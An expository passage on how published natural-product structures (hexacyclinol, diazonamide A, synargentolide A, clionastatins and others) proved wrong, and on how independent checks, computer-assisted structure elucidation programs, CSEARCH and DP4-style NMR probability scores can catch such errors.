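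Patchouli alcohol is a terpene, and terpene skeletons are prone to rearrange. When a reaction leaves one carbon with a positive charge, a neighbouring bond can shift to it. A chemist today would probably notice the rearrangement from the NMR spectra of the intermediates, but such spectra were much less informative in 1961.

Crystallography corrected the structure. DrugFuture's *Patchouli Alcohol*, a reference entry on the compound, credits the revision to Dobler and colleagues in 1963. They crystallised the alcohol's diester of chromic acid, in which a chromium atom links two molecules of patchouli alcohol. Their result did not depend on any synthesis of the alcohol, so a rearrangement in Büchi's synthesis could not mislead them. They had to assume that the alcohol kept its skeleton when it formed the diester, which was fairly safe because the reaction takes place at the OH group and normally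 leaves the carbon–carbon bonds alone.

### Hexacyclinol

Büchi's group made the right compound and misjudged its structure, but with hexacyclinol it isn't clear what the chemist made. Hexacyclinol's discoverers isolated 25 milligrams of it from a Siberian fungus, *Panus rudis*, and in 2002 proposed a highly strained structure containing an endoperoxide, a ring with two oxygen atoms bonded to each other. They inferred the endoperoxide from the chemical shifts of two hydrogens.

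In February 2006 James La Clair, of the Xenobe Research Institute, reported a total synthesis. He declared the proposed structure correct, according to *何を全合成したの?*, an article on the Japanese chemistry site Chem-Station. Feng's 2022 research seminar, *Structural Revision of Natural Products*, lists several reasons for caution. The synthesis took 39 steps, and La Clair, the paper's only author, reported isolating 3.6 grams of the second-to-last compound in one run. The paper gave no procedures or characterisation data for the intermediates, and no carbon shifts for any of the three final products.

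Scott Rychnovsky, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, tested the published structure of hexacyclinol without synthesizing the compound. In *Predicting NMR Spectra by Computational Methods*, Rychnovsky (2006) compared the carbon shifts computed for that structure with those measured for the natural compound. To check the method's accuracy, he first tried it on three other oxygen-rich natural products. Their average errors were 1.2 to 1.9 ppm, and no carbon was off by more than 3.8 ppm. For the published structure of hexacyclinol, the average error was 6.8 ppm. Five of its 23 carbons were off by more than 10 ppm, and the worst was off by 22 ppm.

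Rychnovsky proposed a different structure, related to panepophenanthrin, another compound from the same fungus. The proposed structure did not fit well at first. With the original matching of signals to atoms, the average error was 4.2 ppm and the largest was 18.5 ppm. Exchanging the signals of two carbons reduced the average to 2.9 ppm. Feng notes that the original chemists could have confused these carbons because their signals lay close together in the two-dimensional spectra. Computing a different shape for the molecule then reduced the average to 1.8 ppm and the largest error to 5.2 ppm. Both changes were reasonable, but with enough changes of this kind a chemist could also make a wrong structure fit.

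John Porco's group at Boston University, working with Rychnovsky, tested the revised structure by synthesizing it. The group had made panepophenanthrin before, but treating it with mildly acidic methanol did not give hexacyclinol, so they used another route. Porco, Su and colleagues (2006) obtained spectra of the natural compound from the institute in Jena where chemists had isolated it, and the hydrogen spectrum of their product matched. A crystal structure also agreed with Rychnovsky's proposal. Neither result depended on the adjustments to the calculation.

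This left the question of how La Clair could have made a different molecule with the same spectrum. According to Chem-Station, La Clair replied that the two structures were so similar that hydrogen NMR could not distinguish them, and that the carbon spectra were not comparable because the solvents differed. Different natural products can have practically the same spectra. *Same data, different structures* (2015) describes two such sets, the fusarins G1/G2 and G3/G4. But the fusarins in each set differ only in configuration, while the two hexacyclinol structures differ in constitution. Later DFT calculations predicted that the hydrogen spectra of the two hexacyclinol structures would differ in many features.

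The published spectrum also had odd features. Feng points out that the solvent signal was at 7.5 ppm, although chloroform normally appears near 7.3. According to a footnote in the paper, the instrument's operator had added this signal, incorrectly and against the author's request. The lines were unusually regular and lacked the tiny side signals, called satellites, that carbon-13 atoms normally cause.

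The journal retracted the paper in 2012, by agreement with La Clair. Retraction Watch's *Chemistry journal and author retract paper dogged by questions since its publication* (2012) reprints the notice, which cites insufficient supporting information that "prevents validation of the synthetic claims". The notice does not find misconduct or establish what La Clair had made. La Clair told Retraction Watch that many published syntheses lack similar data, and called for better ways to check and publish raw spectra.

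At the time, the Harvard chemist E. J. Corey remarked that in synthetic chemistry "the corrections usually come quickly and cleanly." That was true of the structure, since Porco's group had confirmed the correct one by the end of August 2006, but it took six years to withdraw the report that had supported the wrong one.

The step that failed here was the reporting of the comparison. A reader of a synthesis paper has not seen the two samples match, and a reviewer cannot repeat 39 steps to find out whether they do. Checking the spectra and the data for each intermediate takes much less work, but it is useful only if the author supplies them and they are genuine. In *Retraction*, Kumar, Pandey and colleagues (2019) withdrew their 2012 synthesis of the natural product passifloricin A because its NMR spectra had been inappropriately altered.

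### Diazonamide

Diazonamide A, a toxin from a sea squirt, interested chemists because it stops cancer cells from dividing. Its discoverers isolated 54 milligrams of it and 132 milligrams of a close relative, diazonamide B. NMR gave them fragments of the structure, but they needed crystallography to join them. Neither compound formed good enough crystals, according to the student magazine Science Notes (2002). William Fenical's group therefore made a derivative of diazonamide B, which Feng identifies as a *p*-bromobenzamide, and in 1990 sent a tiny crystal of it to Jon Clardy at Cornell University.

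Nobody had crystallised diazonamide A. The chemists inferred its core from that of diazonamide B, because the two had similar NMR spectra, and added the amino acid valine to account for the remaining mass. Any error in reading the crystal would carry over to A.

The crystal structure showed the right overall shape but had an oxygen atom in place of a nitrogen atom bonded to a hydrogen. X-rays scatter off electrons, and the two scatter them similarly because oxygen has eight electrons and an NH group also has eight, seven from nitrogen and one from hydrogen. The hydrogen is often too faint to locate. Crystallographers often have to decide between such atoms partly on chemical grounds.

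The hydrogen spectrum of the natural compound contained a sign of the error. The signal from the hydrogen on carbon 11 was split by a neighbouring hydrogen of the kind found in OH and NH groups. The chemists took this for an OH group, but the crystal structure had no OH there, only a closed ring containing an oxygen. They therefore supposed that the ring had closed, with loss of water, while they were making the derivative. If the ring contains an NH instead of the oxygen, this reaction is unnecessary, because the ring can be closed in the natural compound and still have the hydrogen that splits the signal.

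The mass spectrum of diazonamide A seemed to support the original structure. The measured mass agreed with the calculated one to within 0.0001 units, provided that the molecule had lost water in the instrument. But the correct structure has the same composition as the original one minus water. It has an NH in the core where the chemists had drawn an oxygen, and an OH at the end of the molecule where they had drawn an NH2 group, so the two mistakes cancelled out in the mass. Diazonamide B lacks the end group, so the mistake in the core affected its calculated mass. The proposed structure should have given a signal at 744.04 after losing water, but the measured signal was near 743, about the value expected for the structure with nitrogen.

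Patrick Harran's group exposed the error in 2001 by synthesizing the proposed structures of A and the crystallized derivative. The NMR spectrum of the synthetic derivative differed slightly from the reported one. The synthetic version of A broke down under the chromatography conditions that Fenical's group had used to isolate the natural compound, and it did not lose water in the mass spectrometer.

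Harran's group then re-examined the crystal data. The bond between the supposed oxygen and a neighbouring ring was 1.433 ångströms long, while the longest known bond of that type was 1.409. The atom's "temperature factor", which describes how spread out its electrons seem to be, was 7.4, against an average of 4.8 for the atoms around it. A high value can mean an atom is moving a lot, but it can also mean the model has put too heavy an atom in that position. NMR measurements that link hydrogens to nitrogens showed four NH groups, one of them next to carbon 11, and that the hydrogens of the supposed NH2 group at the end of the molecule were not attached to nitrogen.

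K. C. Nicolaou's group confirmed the revised structure by synthesizing it. *Chemistry and biology of diazonamide A* (Nicolaou, Chen and colleagues, 2004) describes this as an even harder puzzle than the original. *Diazonamide dot-com* (2016), a commentary on Harran's papers, quotes the first reaction of one group that had been working on the wrong target as "intense disappointment and frustration".

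A biological test would probably not have caught this error. In *Diazonamide A and a synthetic structural analog*, Cruz-Monserrate, Vervoort and colleagues found that a version of diazonamide A with an oxygen in place of one nitrogen was active. By contrast, the wrong structure of the drug candidate TIC10 was discovered because the compound made from it was inactive.

Hydrogen atoms can be misinterpreted even in crystals of much smaller molecules. In 1996 chemists reported that crystals of a compound with only five carbons contained intact molecules of hydrogen bromide (HBr), a strong acid, beside a base. That is surprising, because an acid normally gives its hydrogen to a base. In *HBr or not HBr?* (2019), Piontek, Morgenstern and colleagues redetermined the structure and concluded that the earlier chemists had probably misinterpreted a hydrogen atom.

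### Synargentolide A

Chemists judged two different spectra to be the same in the case of synargentolide A, a compound from a South African plant of the mint family. The discoverers had determined its configuration by breaking the compound down with alkali and using acetone to join pairs of its OH groups into rings. The two methyl groups on one of these rings had different carbon shifts, which implied a particular ring shape and therefore a particular arrangement of the stereocentres.

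When other chemists synthesized the proposed structure, its spectra did not match those of the natural compound. In a further study, chemists made another stereoisomer, compared its hydrogen spectrum with the natural compound's by eye, and proposed it as the correct structure. Chhetri and colleagues note that this revision was also wrong.

A numerical comparison overturned the assignment. A program simulates a spectrum from a list of chemical shifts and coupling constants, then adjusts the list until the simulation reproduces the measured spectrum. The chemists did this for both compounds and compared the two lists. The differences were slight, but enough to show that the compounds were not the same. The chemists then used DFT to compute the coupling constants of four possible stereoisomers, and the results pointed to a third structure.

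The visual comparison failed because several wrong stereoisomers would also have shown a general resemblance. After one failed synthesis, a chemist may also be inclined to stop at a closer resemblance.

Nobody is sure why the original assignment went wrong. Chhetri and colleagues suggest that the treatment may have inverted a stereocentre, since it involved two and a half days in sodium hydroxide, then acid and brief heating to 100 °C. If so, the discoverers made a mistake similar to Büchi's, correctly analysing the product but wrongly assuming that the reaction had left part of the molecule unchanged.

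### When a check shares an assumption with the answer

A check can only catch errors that would change its result. Feng notes that the developers of TIC10 confirmed its structure by mass spectrometry alone. The correct structure has the same formula as the wrong one, so the test would have given the same result for either.

The shared assumption is harder to spot when the check seems to be a different kind of evidence. Diazonamide's discoverers had NMR, mass spectrometry and crystallography, but they used one result to interpret another. They explained the disagreement between the NMR data and the crystal by a loss of water, and they also needed a loss of water to explain the mass spectrum of diazonamide A. This made the agreement between the methods much weaker evidence than it appeared to be.

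Suppose two checks each miss 50 out of 1,000 wrong structures. If their failures are unrelated, only about two or three wrong structures will pass both (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5). But if 30 of the 50 misses come from an assumption that both checks share, at least 30 will pass both. The second check then catches at most 20 of the 50 errors that the first missed, however carefully chemists do it.

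A second check is most useful if it would fail for different reasons than the first, even when it is less reliable on its own. Rychnovsky's calculation was less precise than a comparison of two measured spectra, but it was right about hexacyclinol because it did not rely on a reported synthesis.

Checks can also cast doubt on a correct answer. *Marine Pyrrole Alkaloids*, a review, gives the example of nagelamide D, isolated in 2004. Five years later another group synthesized the proposed structure and found that its NMR data did not match the published data. They could say only that either the structure or the data were wrong. Later work by the same group, including crystallography, supported the structure. When two checks disagree, chemists sometimes need a third to find out which is wrong.

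The extra work is often small once someone has made the compound. *Total Synthesis and Structural Revision of Rhabdobranin Reveals a Cryptic Gram-Negative Antibiotic* reports that the synthetic and natural samples had largely the same spectra, with small discrepancies at three carbons that could have come from differences in the measurement. The chemists injected both samples together into a chromatography column. Identical compounds would have come out as a single peak, but there were two, so the samples were different stereoisomers.

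The table lists some second checks that would suit the errors described above. The times are rough estimates for a well-equipped laboratory.

| Second check | What it takes | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Running the natural and synthetic samples through chromatography together | Traces of both samples and about an hour per run | A stereoisomer with a very similar spectrum |
| Fitting both hydrogen spectra numerically | The raw spectra and a few hours or days | Small differences that the eye misses |
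| NMR linking hydrogens to nitrogens | Several milligrams and some hours of instrument time | An OH group mistaken for an NH group, or the reverse |
| A crystal structure of the synthetic product | A good crystal and usually a few days | An unnoticed rearrangement during the synthesis |

These checks are minor additions to a synthesis that takes months or years. For example, a crystallographer at Cornell, whom Porco's group thanks in its acknowledgements, determined the crystal structure of hexacyclinol for them. However, most of these checks need some of the natural compound or its raw spectra, and both may be gone by the time anyone has doubts. Deciding in advance how large a discrepancy counts as a mismatch would also help, since it takes no extra work and makes a mismatch harder to explain away afterwards.

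When the first check was the easy one, the second takes much more work. Chemists had used the structure of a single crystal to work out how the fragments of diazonamide connected, and only a total synthesis ten years later exposed the mistake. The NMR measurement that located the nitrogen takes far less work than a synthesis. Someone could in principle have tried it earlier on the 54 milligrams of natural material, though it was less routine in 1991. Nobody had a strong reason to, because the crystal structure seemed to have settled the question.

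## Programs that generate every structure consistent with the data

Synthesis tests one proposed structure at a time, and after a mismatch the chemist still has to think of the next one. Programs for computer-assisted structure elucidation (CASE) instead start from the spectra, generate every structure that fits the data, and rank the results. If one structure fits much better than the rest, the chemist has direct evidence for the uniqueness claim.

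Even small formulas have a very large number of possible structures. Pereira and Aires-de-Sousa (2018), in *Computational Methodologies in the Exploration of Marine Natural Product Leads*, cite a count of more than 109 million for C8H6N2O, which has only 11 atoms besides hydrogen. PubChem, a public database of about 90 million compounds, contained 1,911 of them. Many of the others would be too strained or reactive to isolate, but a chemist who considers only relatives of known compounds searches a tiny part of the list. CASE programs can cover far more of it because they use the spectra to exclude large groups of structures without building them.

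### From spectra to a ranked list

The best-documented program is ACD/Structure Elucidator, which the Toronto company Advanced Chemistry Development (ACD/Labs) sells. Elyashberg and Williams, who helped develop it, describe these steps:

1. The chemist enters the molecular formula, the chemical shifts, the pairing of hydrogens with carbons, and the COSY and HMBC correlations.
2. The program draws a connectivity diagram. This shows each carbon with its hydrogens, the other atoms in the formula, and a line between any two atoms that share a correlation. By default, an HMBC line means two or three bonds.
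3. The program labels each carbon according to its shift, using a table compiled from about 135,000 known structures. A label might indicate that the carbon has a double bond, or that it cannot be next to an oxygen or nitrogen. The user can change the labels.
4. The program checks the diagram for contradictions and then joins the atoms in every way that the formula, labels and correlations allow.
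5. It discards structures with very unusual groups of atoms or implausible shifts. It also removes duplicates, which arise because the same structure can appear several times with the signals matched to different atoms.
6. It predicts the carbon shifts of every remaining structure and ranks the structures by their average deviation from the measured shifts.

The predictions are fast because they rely on data from known compounds instead of quantum mechanics. One method looks up carbons with similar surroundings in a database, another uses a neural network, and a third adds up the typical effects of neighbouring groups. A laptop can calculate 10,000 to 30,000 shifts a second. For the right structure, the predicted shifts usually differ from the measured ones by less than 3 ppm on average. If the best few candidates are too close to separate, the chemist can compute their spectra more accurately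 by DFT, which takes hours instead of seconds.

Using these programs to check whether another structure fits the data better than a published one takes the same steps as finding a structure from scratch, so starting with the published structure saves almost no work. The comparison with logical formulas would lead us to expect this. The difference is that for many molecules the whole search now takes seconds.

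The list is complete only if the assumptions behind it are right. A wrong formula, a wrong label or an overly strict filter excludes the right structure before the ranking starts, and the user cannot tell from the list that it is missing. Panaxolide's discoverers had mistaken a bromine atom for an OH group, so no run with the published formula could have produced the right structure.

### Allowing for longer correlations

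HMBC correlations that span four or more bonds cause the same problem. If the program treats such a correlation as spanning two or three bonds, it excludes the correct structure. The developers addressed this with fuzzy structure generation, which allows a set number of correlations, *m*, to be non-standard.

The program cannot identify these correlations in advance, so it tries different combinations. For each combination, it usually ignores the *m* suspect correlations, generates structures from the others, and adds the results to a common list. With 60 correlations, there are 60 ways to choose one suspect, 1,770 to choose two, and about 5.5 million to choose five.

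Contradictions in the connectivity diagram often narrow the search. Cleospinol A, the 20-carbon compound with 15 non-standard correlations, had about 40 billion possible combinations. The program reduced these to 18 million, finished in 29 minutes and ranked the right structure first.

However, the test for contradictions fails to detect non-standard correlations about 10% of the time. Elyashberg and Williams tried fuzzy generation on about 100 natural products whose spectra contained such correlations. In 13 cases the program detected nothing wrong, and the user had to raise *m* one step at a time until the right structure appeared. The user could recognize that structure because it was already known, but with a new compound the user has to decide when to stop raising *m* without knowing the right structure.

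### Twelve structures that chemists had tested by synthesis

In a 2023 study, Elyashberg and colleagues ran the program on twelve natural products that other chemists had already examined by synthesis. The chemists had revised the published structure of eleven. For the twelfth, clionastatin A, they had made part of the molecule and thought this confirmed the proposed structure. Elyashberg and colleagues concluded that CASE and DFT could have made the synthesis unnecessary in all twelve cases.

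The method worked well on macahydantoin B. Its discoverers had assigned the structure by analogy with a related compound, and another group had corrected it by synthesis. Elyashberg and colleagues first predicted the carbon shifts of the original structure, which takes less than a few seconds. For almost all the carbons in one half of the molecule, the predictions differed from the measured values by more than 3 ppm. The largest difference was 7.76 ppm, and the errors were enough to raise suspicion about the structure.

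They then entered the NMR data and allowed one non-standard correlation. The program generated 1,987 structures in six seconds. Filtering left 161, and removing duplicates left 124. The revised structure ranked first without user intervention, and its DP4 score, a probability calculated from the fit, was 99.99%. The correlations came from a corrigendum by the original group, so a reader of the first paper alone might have had less data to enter.

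| Compound | Two-dimensional data | Structures generated | Left after filtering and removing duplicates | Generation time | Rank of the accepted constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macahydantoin B | Yes | 1,987 | 124 | 6 s | 1 |
| Clionastatin A | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 s | 1 |
| Pyrostatin B | Yes | 18 | 16 | 1 s | 1 |
| Madurastatin C1 | Yes | 6,672 | 712 | 2 min | 1 |
| Dichomitol | Yes | 2,208 | 269 | 2 s | 1 |
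| Samoquasine A | Yes | 182 | 73 | 4 s | 1 |
| Palmarumycin B6 | No | 13,524 | 209 | 30 s | 1 |
| Nocarbenzoxazole G | No | 552 | 22 | 4 s | 2 |
| Hetiamacin A | No | 172,800 | 60 | 3 min 15 s | 1 |
| Uniflorine A | No | 6,674,400 | 13 | 6 min 30 s | In the top three |
| Altechromone A | No | 396,696 | 42 | 2 min 20 s | 1 |
| Aruncin B | No | 20,918 | 4,556 | 12 s | 1 |

Samoquasine A, a compound from the seeds of a tropical fruit tree, shows how much time a quick check might save. Chemists proposed a structure in 2000. Two years later the same group withdrew it and identified the compound as perlolidine, a known substance, without explaining why. In 2003 another group synthesized the original structure, found that its spectra did not match those of the natural compound, and proposed a third structure. Chemists synthesized that one in 2007, and it did not match either. In 2008 two chemists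 computed the carbon shifts of 48 isomers and concluded that the compound was perlolidine, which a synthesis confirmed in 2018.

When Elyashberg and colleagues entered the data from 2000, strict generation produced no structures, which indicated that at least one correlation was non-standard. Fuzzy generation then took four seconds, and perlolidine ranked first, with the 2003 proposal 38th. The right answer was in print after two years, so most of the delay in what they describe as an 18-year saga was in convincing other chemists. They say a computer could have ended the saga almost instantly. A ranked list of alternatives would have given other chemists a reason to accept the correction.

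The result for nocarbenzoxazole G was less clear-cut. No two-dimensional data were available, so the user kept a two-ring fragment of the published structure whose shifts looked right, and the program rebuilt the rest. The right structure ranked second of 22 and the published one 14th. DFT then moved the right structure to first place, with a typical error of 2.01 ppm, compared with 2.39 and 2.71 ppm for the next-best candidates and 8.69 ppm for the published structure. The calculation was therefore strong evidence against the published structure, but much weaker evidence about which structure should replace it.

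### Dichomitol and when to stop

For the fungal compound dichomitol, strict generation returned only the published structure, which was wrong. When the program allowed one non-standard correlation, that structure still ranked first of 28. The connectivity diagram contained no contradictions. The average deviation was acceptable, although four of the five carbons in one ring were outside the normal range.

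Elyashberg and colleagues then allowed two non-standard correlations. The program generated 2,208 structures in two seconds, and 269 remained at the end. The correct structure ranked first, with the smallest average and maximum deviations.

It is hard to see how a user in 2004 would have known to allow that many exceptions. The usual warning signs are a contradiction in the diagram, an empty list, or an average deviation above about 5.5 ppm for the best structure, and none of them appeared for dichomitol. A cautious user might have kept allowing more exceptions until the top structure stopped changing. But the top structure was the same with no exceptions and with one, so this user would have stopped too early and felt reassured. The only hint was the four carbons with large deviations, which the user would have had to take more seriously than the average deviation.

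A better rule would be to keep raising the allowance for as long as computing time permits, and see whether any new structure fits clearly better. But this also lengthens the list of candidates, which for dichomitol grew from 1 to 28 to 269, and a longer list is more likely to include wrong structures that fit well by chance. DFT can help by predicting how strong each supposed long-range signal should be. For dichomitol, the relevant calculated coupling constants were between 1.3 and 1.7 Hz in magnitude, large enough to explain the signals. A candidate that needed a strong signal where the calculation gave almost no coupling would be suspect.

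The synthesis that refuted the published structure in 2006 took far more work, but it did not depend on guessing how many signals were unusual.

### Clionastatin

Clionastatins A and B are chlorinated steroids from a burrowing sponge. Their discoverers proposed the structures in 2004 from NMR data and could not obtain a crystal structure. Tartakoff and Vanderwal (2014), in *A Synthesis of the ABC Tricyclic Core of the Clionastatins*, made three of the four rings and reported "strong support for the original structural proposal". In the 2023 study, the program generated two structures for clionastatin A and kept only the published one. Elyashberg and colleagues called it the only structure that could be deduced from the original data.

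Two years earlier, however, Ju, Wang and colleagues had synthesized both complete molecules and found that the published configuration was wrong at carbon 14 (*Asymmetric Total Synthesis of Clionastatins A and B*, 2021). The syntheses took 16 and 17 steps, according to ChemistryViews, and the products' hydrogen spectra and optical rotations agreed well with those of the natural compounds. The 2023 study cites the partial synthesis from 2014 but not the 2021 work.

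The program tested only the constitution, which it got right. The review *The role of computer-assisted structure elucidation (CASE) programs* notes that the four programs it compares give only flat skeletal structures. The published structure also passed a check by synthesis in 2014, but that could not have exposed the error either, because carbon 14 is at the junction of the third and fourth rings, and the synthetic fragment had no fourth ring.

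The average deviations for clionastatin A were slightly higher than usual. Elyashberg and colleagues suggest that this was because the molecule is unusual and the database contained no closely related compounds. They may be right, though the wrong configuration could also have contributed.

A program that only lists constitutions, even perfectly, would catch at most 39% of the marine errors that Shen and colleagues collected, because the rest were errors in configuration. To identify the configuration of dichomitol, Elyashberg and colleagues had to compute the shifts of 16 stereoisomers by DFT.

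### Could chemists have skipped the syntheses?

The clionastatin synthesis revealed an error that the program could not detect, so the study's conclusion is wrong in at least that case. The conclusion is more plausible for the other cases, but the evidence has several weaknesses.

Elyashberg and colleagues knew the right answers before they started. This matters because they made choices during the analysis, such as allowing two non-standard correlations for dichomitol and deciding which fragment of nocarbenzoxazole G to keep. For uniflorine A, they removed structures containing an oxetane, a four-membered ring with one oxygen, because these are rare in natural products. This was reasonable, but some natural products do contain an oxetane, including the cancer drug paclitaxel. A chemist who did not know the answer might have chosen differently, or made the same choice and thrown out the right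 structure.

Half of the twelve cases also lacked two-dimensional data. For hetiamacin A, the program therefore predicted the HMBC signals of the wrong structure and searched for other structures compatible with them. This works only if the right structure would give the same signals, and Elyashberg and colleagues advise against it as a routine method. The program ranked the right constitution first in all six cases with real two-dimensional data, which is much stronger evidence, though the sample is small.

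Elyashberg works for ACD/Labs, which sells the program, and the other three authors work at the drug company Merck. This is a reason to want tests by people with no stake in the software, though it does not make the results wrong. The review of four CASE programs proposed a challenge match between their developers, which would be a good start.

The most serious gap in the study by Elyashberg and colleagues is the lack of a control set of correct structures. The study shows that the program raises doubts about wrong structures, but not how often it raises doubts about correct ones. In the first-round reports published with the study, none of the three referees asked for such a control, and one recommended accepting the paper as it stood.

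False alarms occur. Aquatolide's accepted structure had average deviations well above 3 ppm, and only a DFT calculation removed the suspicion that it was wrong. Elyashberg and Williams describe an older test that gives a rough idea of the rate. They ran the program on 60 natural products, mostly from papers published in 2000, and the published structure ranked first for 58 and second for the other two. If all 60 published structures were correct, the program wrongly favoured another structure in about 3% of cases. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%.

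Suppose 30 of 1,000 published structures have the wrong constitution, roughly in line with the error rates estimated earlier, and the program catches all 30. With a 3% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 29 correct structures, so about half of the structures it flagged would be wrong. With a 10% rate, it would flag 97 correct structures, and about a quarter of those flagged would be wrong. A warning would therefore not refute a structure, but it would be a reason to look further, and a chemist could investigate 60 or even 130 structures far more easily than 1,000.

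### Blind trials and real unknowns

The closest thing to an independent test is a series of trials that ACD/Labs ran from 2003 to 2011. *Blind trials of computer-assisted structure elucidation software* (Moser, Elyashberg and colleagues, 2012) describes these trials, in which scientists sent in spectra without revealing the structure. Of the 112 data sets received, the paper counts 100 as agreements. The other 12 included wrong answers, data too poor to use and molecules too large for the program at the time.

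The result of 100 agreements out of 112 uses a broad definition of "agreement", which includes cases in which the submitter was not confident enough to confirm the structure or never replied. In ten trials, nobody knew the structure beforehand. In two of the 100 agreements, the accepted structures ranked 28th and 80th, because many candidates had similar deviations and the submitters did not believe the top one. The chemists used their own knowledge to correct the ranking. All the authors were employees, former employees or collaborators of the company.

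The trials are more useful for measuring how long checking takes. On average, processing the spectra took 84 minutes, searching a library of known compounds took three, and generating structures took 26. Only the processing needs much human attention. For one year's new marine and microbial compounds, roughly 1,600 of them, it would take about 2,240 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Synthesizing them all would take far longer. So checking constitution takes little time, provided that the spectra are good and the user makes sensible choices.

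Some real unknowns have taken much more effort. In 1991 chemists collected spectra of an alkaloid with the formula C31H20N4 but could not assemble a structure that fitted them. About a decade later, a spectroscopist spent roughly 48 hours working with the program to resolve ambiguous signals. The program then generated 266 distinct structures in ten seconds. The chemists accepted the second-ranked structure, quindolinocryptotackieine, because it agreed with an NOE signal and with the fragments in the mass spectrum. The accepted structure for a breakdown product of a related alkaloid also ranked second and was also chosen because of NOE signals.

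Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the ranking may be less reliable on difficult unknowns than in the retrospective studies. They also show that the ranking can be useful without being perfect, because a chemist can use a list with the right structure near the top to choose the next experiment. For breitfussin A, from an Arctic marine animal, the program ran for more than 48 hours, generated 4.5 million structures and kept 505. An atomic force microscope image of a single molecule then matched the higher-ranked of the two best candidates.

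The full search can take too long for molecules with very few hydrogens. Elyashberg and Williams describe three alkaloids for which the program could not finish in 48 hours, because half of each skeleton had no hydrogens to give correlations. They solved the problem by giving the program 342 fragments taken from known relatives. This reintroduced the assumption that a new compound resembles its relatives, which had misled the discoverers of macahydantoin B. The resulting list is complete only among structures built from those fragments.

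In 2024, *Gentiana capitata Buch.–Ham. ex D.Don Cell Suspension Culture* described a run in which a program generated 197,109 structures for a plant compound and kept 484. The best two had nearly identical scores under one prediction method (5.089 and 5.103, where lower is better) but clearly different scores under another (1.359 and 1.751). *NMR-Solver*, a 2026 paper on a program that assembles likely candidates instead of a complete list, reports correcting two misassigned structures from the literature. In another case, the program missed the right structure because its shift predictions were inaccurate.

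### Improbable natural products

Someone has to choose which published structures a program will check. In *Reassignment of Improbable Natural Products Identified through Chemical Principle Screening* (2022), Elyashberg, Novitskiy and colleagues looked for structures that should not be stable, then corrected them using a mix of chemical reasoning, synthesis, CASE and computed spectra. ACD/Labs counts nine revisions.

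One of them was dichocetide D, from a marine fungus. Its published structure had two carbons that each held both a chlorine atom and an OH group. Such groups normally break down and release hydrogen chloride, so a chemist could doubt the structure without looking at the spectra. In *Dichocetide D*, Elyashberg (2022) reports that some of the carbon shifts predicted for the published structure were off by up to 13 ppm. The connectivity diagram passed every test for contradictions, yet strict generation produced no structures. Fuzzy generation took half a second and left four structures, the best of which matched the measured shifts very closely.

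*Structural Reassignment of Two Polyenol Natural Products*, a follow-up by Kutateladze, Bates and colleagues (2023), corrected two more strange structures. The compounds turned out to be adenosine and uridine, building blocks of RNA and among the best-known molecules in biology.

Screening by eye takes little effort and evidently finds real errors, but only in structures that look wrong to a chemist. Most of the misassigned marine compounds did not look wrong. To catch those, someone would have to run a check on every new structure.

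### An automatic referee

Wolfgang Robien, a chemist at the University of Vienna, has built a system called CSEARCH that predicts a proposed structure's carbon shifts from some 340,000 curated spectra and compares them with the reported shifts. It also searches 520 million predicted spectra for a known compound that fits the data better. If the predicted and reported shifts differ greatly for some carbons, it generates alternatives by changing the structure around those carbons only. The list of alternatives is therefore incomplete, so CSEARCH can find a better structure but cannot show that none exists.

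*The Advantage of Automatic Peer-Reviewing of 13C-NMR Reference Data Using the CSEARCH-Protocol* (Robien, 2021) examined 10,039 published spectra from the journal *Molecules* and compared the results with those for five other journals. In 3.4% of the *Molecules* entries, at least one signal was more than 20 ppm from its predicted value. In the other journals, the share ranged from 1.3% to 2.7%. Across all six journals, the total was 1,761 of 106,403 entries, or about 1.7%. The true share of faulty data was probably higher, because the people collecting the spectra had already skipped those that looked wrong at first glance.

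These are not rates of wrong structures, because many of the flagged entries had a typing error, such as 32.2 ppm for 132.2, or had the right signals matched to the wrong atoms. One paper gave the same carbon shifts for two different compounds. A threshold of 20 ppm also misses most subtle errors. Errors in configuration alone, such as mucoxin's, usually shift signals by only a few ppm.

Robien shows CSEARCH proposing a replacement structure in two cases. For moracin M, a known plant compound that one paper had drawn incorrectly, CSEARCH generated 1,794 alternatives. The correct structure ranked first, with an average deviation of 1.42 ppm, and the published one ranked 66th, with 2.46 ppm. For a synthetic steroid, the published structure ranked 358th of 1,591, and a more plausible one ranked second. However, the measured data did not quite match those already reported for a stereoisomer of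 the replacement, and Robien says someone would have to go back to the original measurements.

In an earlier abstract, *Computer-assisted fully automatic structure revision of organic natural products*, Robien (2019) reports checking about 700,000 carbon spectra this way. In many cases the program's alternative agreed fully with a revision chemists had already published. This is encouraging, although the abstract does not include how often the two disagreed.

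*The Three Pillars of Natural Product Dereplication*, a study by outside users on recognising known compounds, reports that CSEARCH returns a ranked list of structures within minutes and may put the right one at or near the top. The results are hard to use if the submitted data are not accurate enough, partly because most of the structures in the CSEARCH database are synthetic compounds.

Robien wants journals to run such a check automatically on submitted papers and to give the report to the reviewers. This would take a reviewer a few minutes and catch some errors before others relied on them. One paper in *Molecules* drew a plant compound with an extra OH group, although the molecular formula in the same paper had one oxygen fewer. Other chemists later used the wrong drawing in a study of possible malaria drugs.

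## Probability scores from computed NMR spectra

DFT predicts shifts more accurately than the fast prediction programs, so chemists use it to compare stereoisomers and often turn the comparison into a probability. The two best-known scores are DP4, which Jonathan Goodman's group at Cambridge published in 2010, and DP4+, a version that Ariel Sarotti's group in Argentina published in 2015. Chemists can calculate either score from the measured shifts, without a new sample or synthesis. But both scores depend on which structures the chemist chose to compare.

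### From a list of candidates to predicted spectra

Marcarino, Cicetti and colleagues, in *A critical review on the use of DP4+ in the structural elucidation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The chemist lists the candidate structures, usually the stereoisomers that the other evidence has left open.
2. For each candidate, a program searches for conformations, the shapes that a molecule takes as its bonds rotate. This step uses a fast mechanical model that treats bonds roughly as springs.
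3. DFT refines each low-energy conformation, and the chemist removes duplicates.
4. DFT computes the energy of each conformation and the chemical shift of each atom in it.
5. The program averages the shifts over all the conformations, giving more weight to those with lower energy.
6. The chemist compares the averages with the measured shifts.

The averaging matters because a flexible molecule changes shape faster than an NMR instrument can resolve. Suppose a carbon has a shift of 30 ppm in one conformation and 36 ppm in another. If the first conformation is lower in energy by one kilocalorie per mole, it holds about 5.4 times as many molecules as the second at room temperature, and the average shift is 30.9 ppm. If the calculation wrongly favours the second by the same amount, the predicted average is 35.1 ppm, about 4 ppm too high, even if DFT computed the shift in each conformation perfectly.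 Marcarino and colleagues think that such energy errors may matter more than errors in the shifts when chemists compare flexible stereoisomers.

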